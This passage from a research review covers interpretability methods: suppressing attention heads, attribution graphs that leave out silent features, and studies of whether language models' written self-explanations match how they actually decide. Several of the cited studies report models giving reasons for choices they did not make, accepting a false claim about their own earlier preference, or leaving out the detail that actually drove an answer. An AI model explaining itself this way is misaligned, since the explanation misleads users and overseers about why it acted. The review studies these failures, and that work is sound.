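Methods score higher on the performance ratio when they leave out suppressing parts. The ratio would be 1 if circuits of every size matched the full model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports ratios for its own method, GIM, of 2.24 on the name task in GPT-2 and 3.54 in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over the sizes tested, the Gemma circuits therefore favored the right name about three and a half times as strongly as the full model did.

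A method has to recognise negative effects to score well on the performance ratio. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may lead on this ratio because it is better at telling negative parts from positive ones. Its ranking may therefore identify suppressing parts well, even though the best-scoring circuits omit them. For the distance score, they followed the benchmark and ranked connections by the absolute size of their effect, so a strong suppressing connection can enter a circuit early. GIM did about as well as an older method on that score.

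A hypothetical model with four heads shows the difference. The heads add 4, 2, 1 and −3 to the gap between the right and wrong answers, for a total of 4.

| Heads in the circuit | Gap, ranked by signed effect | Faithfulness | Gap, ranked by size of effect | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average faithfulness | | 1.31 | | 0.75 |
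| Average distance from 1 | | 0.31 | | 0.25 |

The signed ranking adds the suppressing head last and gets the better performance ratio. Ranking by size adds it second and gets a slightly better distance. The advantage is small because the two-head circuit contains all of the suppression but only part of the support that normally outweighs it. A low distance doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes suppression either. The one-head circuit leaves out the suppressing head but matches the full model perfectly, because the effects of the three missing heads cancel out.

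Edin and colleagues also explain why testing one part at a time can miss an effect under any of these scores. An attention head divides its attention among earlier positions with a softmax, so the shares always sum to one. If two positions carry the same information and each gets half the attention, blocking either one sends its share to the other and leaves the output unchanged, even though blocking both would change it. The researchers found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. They did not look at suppressing heads separately, but the same thing could happen when a copy-suppressing head attends to a word that occurs twice. Blocking its attention to one copy might do little, since the head could respond to the other.

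GIM reduces the problem by estimating the effect of changing several attention scores together. Edin and colleagues caution that this estimate is unsuitable for questions about what would happen if one score changed alone.

### How much circuits vary with the method

If a researcher concludes from one search that a model has no suppressing parts, that conclusion can depend on how they set up the search. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter, again using GPT-2 small and the name task. It varied seven choices, including the search method, the way of corrupting prompts and the score. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's criterion.

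Mahale used a fixed rule to summarise each circuit by how many parts it had and which layers they were mainly in. Two combinations chosen at random gave different summaries 73.2% of the time. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, the rate fell to 27.1%, versus 38.2% for random circuits. The searches find something real, but the location they give for it still often depends on the settings.

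The choice of score affected the statements more than any other choice, yet fixing it lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. Circuits judged by comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the circuit is removed, almost always met the criterion, while more than 60% of those judged by each of the other three scores failed. As a result, more than three quarters of the pairs that used the same score used comprehensiveness, so the 59.4% figure is weak evidence about the logit difference or divergence.

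Mahale tested one model on one task and did not record whether the circuits contained the negative heads. The ACDC results suggest that this varies too, since whether ACDC's circuits included those heads depended on both the score and the threshold.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers often make stronger causal claims than their experiments support. A researcher may call a circuit a key cause of a behaviour when the evidence is that ablating it changed the behaviour on the tested prompts. That result covers only one way of intervening, and it doesn't rule out other circuits that would pass the same test. A circuit without any suppressing heads could pass, because removing the name movers and the heads that feed them would still change the model's answers.

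Joshi and colleagues also distinguish claims about an intervention's average effect from claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt, which they say need stronger evidence. Most results on negative heads are averages, but a user who asks why the model answered "Mary" wants to know about a single prompt. For a specific intervention, such as disabling head 10.7, a researcher can easily get this evidence by rerunning the prompt and seeing what the model answers. Showing that the head suppressed an answer on that prompt is harder, because the new output also reflects how later heads responded to the change.

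## Features that are silent because they were suppressed

An attention head does something on almost every prompt, so a researcher who patches or deletes each head in turn has a fair chance of finding those that suppress an output. But most features are inactive on any given prompt. A feature may matter to the answer because other features kept it inactive, but the attribution graph, the main tool for tracing features, leaves out inactive features.

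### Building an attribution graph

A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace them with features that are easier to label. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every feed-forward layer in the model, with a penalty for using many features at once. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token on average.

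In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the transcoder's errors as separate terms that nobody can interpret, and fix the attention at its values from the original run. The combined model then gives exactly the original output, though not necessarily by the same steps.

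Fixing the attention makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

effect of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

These effects are the edges of the graph. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges leading into it, and the feature activates if that total passes a threshold. Edges can also start at the prompt's tokens and the error terms, and end at the logits of likely outputs.

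Every edge in a graph is either positive or negative. When the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", its basketball features had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. A graph can therefore show evidence against a rival output, as long as that evidence comes from an active feature.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They score each feature by adding up the strength of every path from it to the outputs, then keep the features that account for about 80% of the total. Before scoring, they replace every edge with its absolute value or set the negative edges to zero, so the score has no sign. With absolute values, a feature that raises a logit along one path and lowers it equally along another can score highly despite having no net effect. A reader has to check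 the signed edges to see whether a feature raised or lowered a logit.

### What the graph leaves out

An inactive feature has zero activity, so its outgoing edges are all zero and it does not appear in the graph. An invented example shows what this can hide. Suppose a "can't answer" feature is active only when its total input is above zero, and each unit of its activity adds 2 to the logit of "I", the first word of "I apologize".

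| | Unknown name | Known name |
|---|---|---|
| Input from features active in any chat | 5 | 5 |
| Input from a "known name" feature | 0 | −7 |
| Total input | 5 | −2 |
| Activity of the "can't answer" feature | 5 | 0 |
| Contribution to the logit of "I" | 10 | 0 |

When the name is known, the graph omits the "can't answer" feature and the edge of −7 that silenced it. The graph doesn't show that the "known name" feature kept the logit of "I" from being 10 higher.

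Naming a foil does not reveal a suppressed feature. If the model answers "Basketball" and the foil is "I", the silent feature contributes zero to both logits, so it contributes zero to their difference. Copy suppression in GPT-2 was easier to detect because head 10.7 was active when it lowered the competing token's logit. To detect the silent feature, a researcher would have to remove the "known name" feature and see the logit of "I" rise by 10.

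The graph represents partial suppression better. If the "known name" feature supplied −3 instead of −7, the "can't answer" feature would still have an activity of 2, and the graph could include both the feature and the edge that weakened it.

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they also hide suppression that acts through attention. In GPT-2, for example, the S-inhibition heads steer other heads away from the repeated name, but a graph takes the resulting attention as given. Ameisen and colleagues show how much this can omit. They asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to features at option B but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, so it could not explain why the model chose B over A or C.

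### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers about Michael Jordan

The invented example simplifies a mechanism that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in Haiku and described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They made up the name Michael Batkin, asked Haiku which sport he plays, and told it to answer in one word. Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

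Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to training. A model trained to continue text will guess a plausible sport, and later training teaches it to decline such questions when it acts as an assistant.

In the graph for the first word of the apology, sports features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards the apology. The "can't answer" features received input from features that respond to chat prompts in general, which suggests they are active by default. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthened them.

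When the question was about Michael Jordan, features related to him activated others that represent a known person or a known answer. These other features lowered the input to the "can't answer" features, which were all inactive or weaker than in the Batkin prompt. The model answered "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features' activity. They used the Batkin and Jordan prompts, as well as two requests to name a paper by a particular researcher:

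| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | "Known answer" features turned up | The model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features turned down | The model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Unfamiliar name" features turned up | The model did not refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" features turned up | The model invented an answer instead of declining |
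| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" and "known person" features turned down | The model eventually declined |

Most of these results fit the account, but the third does not. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They chose their examples from the successes, and they estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

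### A recognised name and an invented answer

The two requests for papers show how the mechanism can fail. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write.

Several of the "known answer" and "known person" features from the Jordan prompt were also active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly, and lowered the input to the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model didn't decline, despite not knowing the answer, because it recognised Karpathy's name. Turning down the "known" features brought back the refusal, which supports this explanation.

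A list of what supported the title would probably include Karpathy's connection with deep learning. That helps explain why the model named this paper rather than one on medieval history, but not why it named a paper rather than answering "I don't know." Someone investigating a false answer will often care more about the second question, whose answer involves features that the ordinary graph omits.

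### Finding the silent features

Researchers can add an inactive feature to an attribution graph if they already suspect that it matters, but it is hard to choose the right one from tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues describe comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focusing on features that were active in at least one of the two.

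This compares inputs, not outputs. Batkin stands in for an unrecognised Michael Jordan, like Jones in Lipton's paresis example, and the choice of stand-in affects what the researchers find. If they had paired the Jordan question with a request for weapon-making instructions, they would probably have found features for harmful requests, which have little to do with why the model was willing to name a sport.

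A feature may be active for Batkin and silent for Jordan because something in the Jordan prompt suppressed it, or because nothing there supported it. To tell which, a researcher has to examine the positive and negative inputs to the silent feature.

Ameisen and colleagues expect paired prompts to be important in many future studies, but they worry about losing one of the method's main benefits, the ability to explore a graph without a hypothesis. For example, a researcher who chooses Batkin for the comparison already suspects that recognising the name matters.

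Combining evidence from many prompts does not solve the problem. Two features can have a large weight between them that never affects the model because they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these accidental connections by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the features are active together. If one feature always silences another, that measure is zero, so the filter removes the connection however strong the suppression is.

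### Searching by ablation

Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching without pairs by ablating active features and looking for silent ones that become active. With about 235 active features per token, testing each one separately in a 20-token prompt would take around 4,700 ablations. Like other tests that remove one part at a time, the search could also miss a feature with two suppressors if either alone is enough to silence it.

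*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a search of this general kind on Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in individual cells. In each of four experiments, Kendiukhov used data from 200 cells, removed 90 to 120 features one at a time, and measured the change in every feature in the later layers studied. The search needed no paired inputs and could detect features that had been silent before the removal.

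The signs in the results are easy to misread, because Kendiukhov calculates each effect as:

effect = activity of the later feature after ablation − its activity before ablation

The paper divides the average effect by its standard deviation and calls negative results "inhibitory". But a negative result means that the later feature weakened when the earlier one was removed, so the earlier feature had been supporting it. In an attribution graph, a negative edge means the opposite:

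| | Negative edge | Positive edge |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | The earlier feature lowers the later one | The earlier feature raises the later one |
| Kendiukhov | The earlier feature had supported the later one | The earlier feature had held the later one down |

For example, the paper gives the connection from a DNA repair feature to a DNA damage response feature a value of −1.87 and labels it inhibitory, but describes the first feature as driving the second. Across the four experiments, 65% to 89% of the connections were labeled inhibitory. A reader used to attribution graphs might conclude that these models work mainly by suppression, although most of the connections show one feature supporting another. Kendiukhov explains in the text that negative effects reflect dependence and positive ones a release from suppression, but the labels suggest the reverse.

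The positive connections, which make up 11% to 35% of the total, are therefore the ones to examine for suppressed features. The paper does not report how many of those features were completely silent before the ablation. Some features may also appear to be released because of the measuring method, which allows at most 32 features to be active at each position in a layer. When an ablation pushes one feature out of the top 32, another can take its place even if nothing in the model had been suppressing it.

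### Holding back a cat in an image generator

Another approach is to build the graph for a silent feature instead of an output. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this for FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns random noise and a written prompt into a picture in four steps. It breaks down a chosen feature's total input rather than its activity, so the graph is informative even when the feature is inactive. For the invented "can't answer" feature, this would show the 5 and the −7 even though the activity was zero.

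The researcher still has to choose the target. Mazur and colleagues found targets by browsing features or comparing prompts. They inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. The graphs are also incomplete. After pruning, other features accounted for 46% of the input to a target in the part of the model that processes the image, and uninterpretable error terms accounted for 30%.

In the graph for a cat feature, they found a feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They call it a "dog suppressor", although what it seems to suppress is cats. They tested it on 12 scenes, each with a dog or a cat, and generated three pictures of each scene under each condition. People then labelled the 36 pictures per condition without knowing what had changed. The interventions multiplied the features' activity by a negative number, which reverses their effects:

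| Prompt | Features changed | Multiplier | Result in 36 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features | −60 | No cat in 32 |
| Dog | Dog suppressor | −60 | A cat in 0 |
| Dog | Dog features | −60 | No dog in 29, a cat in 1 |
| Dog | Dog features and dog suppressor | −20 and −30 | A cat in 13 |

Removing the dog features almost never produced a cat, but changing the suppressor as well produced one in over a third of the pictures. Mazur and colleagues conclude that replacing one animal with another requires acting on both the features that support the first and the feature that suppresses the second. They caution that the changes differed in strength, so the comparison does not isolate the suppressor's effect.

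The multipliers also make the result harder to interpret. Setting the suppressor to zero would test what happens when it stops suppressing cats. Multiplying it by −30 turns its negative edges into strong positive ones, so it may promote cats instead. The result is good evidence that the feature can influence whether a cat appears, but weaker evidence that its normal activity keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

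The same study includes a conflict between active features, which an ordinary signed graph can show. Given the prompt "a white stop sign", FLUX often drew a red one. Features that respond to "stop sign" raised the input to a feature for red, while features for white lowered it by less. On eight prompts with unusual colours, the model produced the requested colour in 36% of pictures. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56%. Suppressing three other features along with it, which the researchers had picked from the graph, raised it to 82%.

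Choosing the three extra features by how often they were active together with the red feature worked nearly as well, at 77%, and the difference was not statistically significant. But these features destroyed the object in 22% of pictures, compared with 14% for the features from the graph.

### When removing an answer does not bring out its rival

Language models have a parallel to the dog that disappeared without a cat taking its place. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, using prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They grouped the features in each attribution graph by how the features responded to several related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, the groups included features for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

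They then tried to replace the answer with one from another prompt, for instance by making the model name Minnesota's capital instead of Indiana's. They suppressed the features for the original city, state and capital and amplified those for the new ones. Often the original answer disappeared, but the model produced generic or incoherent text instead of the intended answer. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers.

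| Type of question | Original answer gone | Intended answer appeared | Original gone, intended answer absent | Original gone with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 23.5% | 44.3% | 87.4% |
| Painters' first names | 37.8% | 4.4% | 36.3% | 74.4% |

One of the figures for books must be wrong, because the original answer cannot have disappeared without a replacement in 66.2% of cases if it disappeared in only 64.4%. The general pattern does not depend on this error.

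In three of the four domains, random features removed the original answer more often than the chosen ones did. A large enough disturbance can remove an answer, so its disappearance is poor evidence that the suppressed features had specifically supported it. The random features almost never produced the intended answer, so its appearance is much better evidence that Birardi and Paulo had labelled the features correctly.

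Some of the failures were due to the settings. When Birardi and Paulo used the best combination of feature groups and strength for each pair, the intended answer appeared in 72.8% of cases for capitals, 77.8% for books, 41.7% for founders and 18.9% for painters. Leaving out the features for the city or character named in the prompt often helped. After a similar search over strengths, the best results for random features ranged from 0% to 7.6%.

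Birardi and Paulo amplified the new answer's features in all these tests, so the results do not show what Gemma would have answered if they had suppressed only the old ones. But a prompt about Dallas has little to do with Saint Paul, the capital of Minnesota, so there may be no suppressed "Saint Paul" feature to find. In Haiku, the features that respond to any chat prompt were already supporting an apology when the model answered "Basketball". Explaining why Haiku answered rather than apologised therefore requires mentioning suppression, whereas to explain why Gemma chose Austin over Saint Paul, it may be enough to say that nothing in the prompt supported Saint Paul.

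## Whether language models mention opposing evidence when they explain themselves

Few users see a heat map or an attribution graph. When they want to know why a language model gave an answer, they ask it to explain. Its explanation can discuss any evidence and any rival answer, so it could meet all three demands. But the explanation is also model output, and it may not match how the model chose its answer.

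### Words for and against a label

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, checked whether written explanations mention words that count against an answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, labelled and explained about 102,000 texts: short descriptions of entities such as albums and companies, news articles, and film reviews. Patil also trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks. These give each word a fixed weight for each label, so its contribution is easy to calculate:

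contribution = prominence of the word in the text × its weight for the label

For each text, Patil took up to five words with the largest positive contributions and up to five with the largest negative ones, then counted how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the average shares for one type of linear classifier, and a second type gave the same pattern.

| Texts | Accuracy | Supporting words mentioned, correct answers | Supporting words mentioned, wrong answers | Contradicting words mentioned, correct answers | Contradicting words mentioned, wrong answers |
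|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity descriptions | 96.9% | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News articles | 84.7% | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 96.5% | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

Explanations of wrong answers mentioned more of the contradicting words. Explanations that listed only supporting evidence could produce this pattern, so it may not show that the model acknowledges the evidence against its mistakes. In the detailed description of the method, a word counts as contradicting if it lowers the score of the label that the linear classifier chose, which may not be the label DeepSeek-R1 chose. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a review positive, while DeepSeek-R1 labels it negative and cites the word "dull". "Dull" then counts as contradicting, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer. Other passages in the paper define contradicting words differently, so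 it is unclear how much of the result this mismatch explains.

Word matching also can't show how a word is used in an explanation. An explanation of a positive label might contain "dull" because it mentions that the reviewer found the opening dull but loved the rest, which acknowledges opposing evidence, or because it describes the film as "never dull", which does not.

The main limit is that the evidence is identified by the linear classifier's weights. A word with a large weight may have had no effect on DeepSeek-R1, which reads words in context. Patil therefore describes the results as agreement with an outside standard, not as faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1's decision process.

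Patil tested whether these words affected DeepSeek-R1 by removing them from the news articles and asking for new labels. Accuracy was 0.8475 without the supporting words, 0.8537 without randomly chosen words and 0.8768 without the contradicting words. Compared with random removal, removing the contradicting words corrected 270 answers and made 98 correct answers wrong, while removing the supporting words corrected 230 and made 276 wrong.

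The contradicting words therefore affected the model. The evidence that the supporting words also affected it is weak, because accuracy without them was about the same as on the complete articles. The test also did not separate the words that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned from those it left out, so it cannot show whether the explanations identified the words that affected the model most.

### Counterfactuals that models write for themselves

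A model's own later answers are a better check on its explanations than another classifier's weights. Researchers can ask a model to write a counterfactual explanation, which is an edited input meant to change its answer, and then give it that input to see whether the answer changes.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven models of up to 70 billion parameters to revise inputs so that their own answers would change. In one example, a Llama model correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When the researchers gave it the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

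With this simple request, no model reached its target on more than 13% of such arithmetic problems. When the earlier conversation stayed in view, the rates rose to between 17% and 86%, probably because the models could repeat the target from it. A model's agreement with its own explanation in the same conversation is therefore little evidence that the explanation is right. The models did better on short film reviews, reaching the target label in 42% to 99% of cases in a new conversation. On the arithmetic problems, first asking the models to identify what had led to their answer raised one Mistral model's rate in a new conversation from 0% to 74%, but the other six models stayed at 10% or below.

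In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest Llama model tested changed its own answer by editing the review for 4% of film reviews, and the largest for 89%. But replacing a review's criticism with praise would change any competent reader's answer, so a model can succeed by understanding reviews without being able to identify what decided its own answer.

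Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. They conclude that this made the explanations less faithful, but their results are mixed. Compared with asking directly for an edit, the extra step raised the success rate in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in 9. It did fairly reliably shift the edits toward passages that people had marked as evidence, which is a reason not to judge explanations by how sensible they look.

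A harder task is to find the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used tasks with fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, such as judging from a house's size and rooms whether it cost more than $1.5 million. They recorded each model's answer to every input, so they knew which changes would alter its answer.

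When asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but often by choosing extreme values. For a house above the price threshold, it gave the largest house allowed 46% of the time. When the models were asked for the smallest change, their average success rate on an income task fell from 97% to 36% because their edits were too small. Across all tasks, the models found a smallest working change only 15% of the time.

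o3 always identified the nearest of four inputs, so arithmetic was not the obstacle for the strongest models. In 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's reasoning, Mayne and colleagues found no attempts to predict the model's own answers. The reasoning described the decision as if another system had made it. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

### Reasons for rejecting a rival

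Models also explain choices by naming what was wrong with the alternative. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models a question and several candidate answers with short profiles. After each choice, Rastogi asked which candidate the model had ruled out and what was missing from that candidate's profile. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact the model said was missing.

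Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the question again. One question was which of two films' directors died later. A Llama model's stated reason for rejecting a third film, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that its profile did not mention the director's death. After Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model chose that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its answer. The model's behaviour therefore matched its stated reason, although a better reason for rejecting the film was that the question was not about it.

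Most cases were less clear. The table counts cases where only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the candidate it had rejected:

| Test | Cases compared | Only the missing fact worked | Only the irrelevant sentence worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four candidates | About 380 | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four candidates | About 310 | 10 | 6 |
| First three models, six candidates | About 550 | 32 | 15 |

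Only the first difference remained significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of comparisons. It also weakened when the two sentences were most alike in fluency. Even in that test, the missing fact decided the outcome in only 25 of about 380 cases. The other stated reasons may still be true, since a candidate may have several faults and correcting one may not be enough to change the outcome.

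The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to a candidate's profile. In the test with six candidates, the sentence drew the model to the rejected candidate but not to one it had never mentioned in 36 cases, and the reverse happened in only 9. Almost any addition to a close rival's profile may therefore change the choice. A researcher who added only the missing fact would overestimate how much the stated reason mattered. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether these reasons caused the original decisions.

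Some models give reasons for a choice they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen models to pick the better of two AI responses and explain why. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response, and asked what made that one stronger. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 objected 99 times out of 100. In the remaining case, it had first chosen response B for steering the conversation towards practical steps, but then praised response A for staying focused and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

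In the main experiment, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first reply had given its choice without reasons. People did no better in a similar experiment by Wu, in which 50 participants missed 91% of the swaps.

A model that accepts the swap can produce fluent arguments against either response, so their fluency doesn't show why it rejected one of them. If the model objects, it has correctly used the earlier conversation, but the reasons it gave there may not have decided its choice.

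### Explanations that help predict later answers

The best evidence in favour of written explanations comes from newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer and explain questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case with one or two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as:

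gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain, meaning the share of prediction errors that the explanations eliminated, ranged from 11% to 37%. Most of this substantial benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. For the three strongest models in each family, the average gain was between 30% and 36%, and it was still between 28% and 33% when Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. They take the small but consistent difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

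Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function's range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained two Qwen models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved considerably, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. In a test with two small models, training one model to predict the other worked as well as training it to predict itself.

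The two studies used different tasks, and an advantage as small as the one Mayne and colleagues found might not show up in the second study. Either way, a model's explanation of itself seems to be mostly an informed guess that another capable model could make.

Among the frontier models for which Mayne and colleagues give figures, 6% to 9% of explanations led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. That principle counts against swerving in both cases, and the explanation didn't mention the sex of the people in the car's path, the only detail that differed.

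Each model answered each question only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should not treat single runs as definitive evidence about faithfulness. But Claude Opus 4.5 reversed its answer to the same dilemma in a similar way, which makes chance a less likely explanation here.

### A test of a stated reason

A fluent explanation of why a model didn't choose the other answer is weak evidence of how it made its choice. The explanation is more useful as a hypothesis, if it is specific enough to test. Suppose a model labels a film review positive, and its explanation is that the reviewer's only complaint, about the film's length, was too mild for a "negative" label. If that is right, making the complaint harsher should make the model more likely to choose "negative".

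A researcher could make that edit and present the new review many times, each in a new conversation. Rastogi's results show why the researcher should also try irrelevant edits of the same length and fluency in the same place. Measuring the logit difference between the two labels would detect effects too small to change the answer. Recording the written answers would also help, because Rastogi found that probabilities and written choices sometimes pointed in opposite directions. If the harsher complaint moved the model towards "negative" clearly more than the irrelevant edits did, the stated reason would have some support.

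This would not reveal opposing evidence that the explanation left out. To find it, the researcher would have to delete each part of the review in turn, note which deletions made the model favour "positive" more strongly, and check whether the explanation mentioned those parts as counting against its answer. That would repeat Patil's comparison, but with the evidence taken from the language model itself instead of from a linear classifier.

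A model could run some of these checks before explaining itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail badly at estimating what they would have decided in other circumstances. It proposes letting a model query a copy of itself under those circumstances, so the model can observe the answer instead of guessing.

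These tests only change inputs, so they cannot show whether the model computed evidence for "negative" and then suppressed it. If a model writes that it seriously considered "negative", checking the claim would require interventions on its internal parts, like those that restored Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to name a paper.

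## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Much of the case for contrastive explanations depends on claims about people. One is that people explain things by contrast without being asked to. Another is that they can work out which foil a question implies. A third, which matters most to anyone building a system, is that a contrast helps people predict what a model will do or make better decisions with it. Each claim could be true without the others, and researchers have tested them in different experiments.

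### Whether people explain by contrast

Psychologists have long suspected that people explain things by contrast with an alternative, called a foil. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) traces the idea that the foil of a why-question is related to what the asker had expected to Denis Hilton's 1990 work. It also cites a 2017 experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which people explained why an item belonged to a category. Their explanations implicitly referred to an alternative category, and this affected how well they learned. So an unstated foil can shape an explanation, but this does not show that every explanation has one.

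*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations given with and without a foil. Paid annotators marked words in 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. One group had to show why a text described, say, a surgeon, and the other had to show why it described a surgeon rather than a physician.

People marked an average of four words with a foil and eight without one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil. Physicians also have medical degrees, so a contrastivist would expect people to leave those words out, just as they would leave out fur when explaining why an animal is a cat rather than a dog.

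But Eberle and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. People who answered different questions agreed about as much as people who answered the same question. Kappa between the two questions ranged from 0.4 to 0.73, depending on the occupation. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast.

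The two findings are compatible. Suppose a biography has 60 words, and people mark eight of them without a foil and only four of those eight with one. Kappa would then be 0.63, well within the reported range, even though the foil halved the number of marked words.

The instructions probably account for some of the difference in length, because Eberle and colleagues told the people with a foil to leave out words that fitted it and told the others to mark every relevant word. Everyone also saw the list of five occupations, so people without a named foil may have explained why the person was a surgeon rather than any of the other four. Although the experiment is good evidence that people can give much of the relevant explanation before anyone names a foil, it is weak evidence that they had no contrast in mind.

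Eberle and colleagues made the same comparison for attributions from nine language models trained to classify the biographies. They measured how similarly the two kinds of attribution ranked the words:

| Model family | Correlation, five medical occupations | Correlation, eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

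The foil made little difference for RoBERTa but often changed the order considerably for T5. Contrastive attributions matched the words people had marked no better than ordinary ones did. The two kinds of attribution were more alike when the model's confidence in its answer was higher, so a foil seems to matter most when the decision is close.

A dentist and a psychologist are easy to tell apart. Eberle and colleagues caution that tasks with hundreds of similar labels could give different results, and a language model chooses its next word from far more options than that.

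### Working out which foil the asker meant

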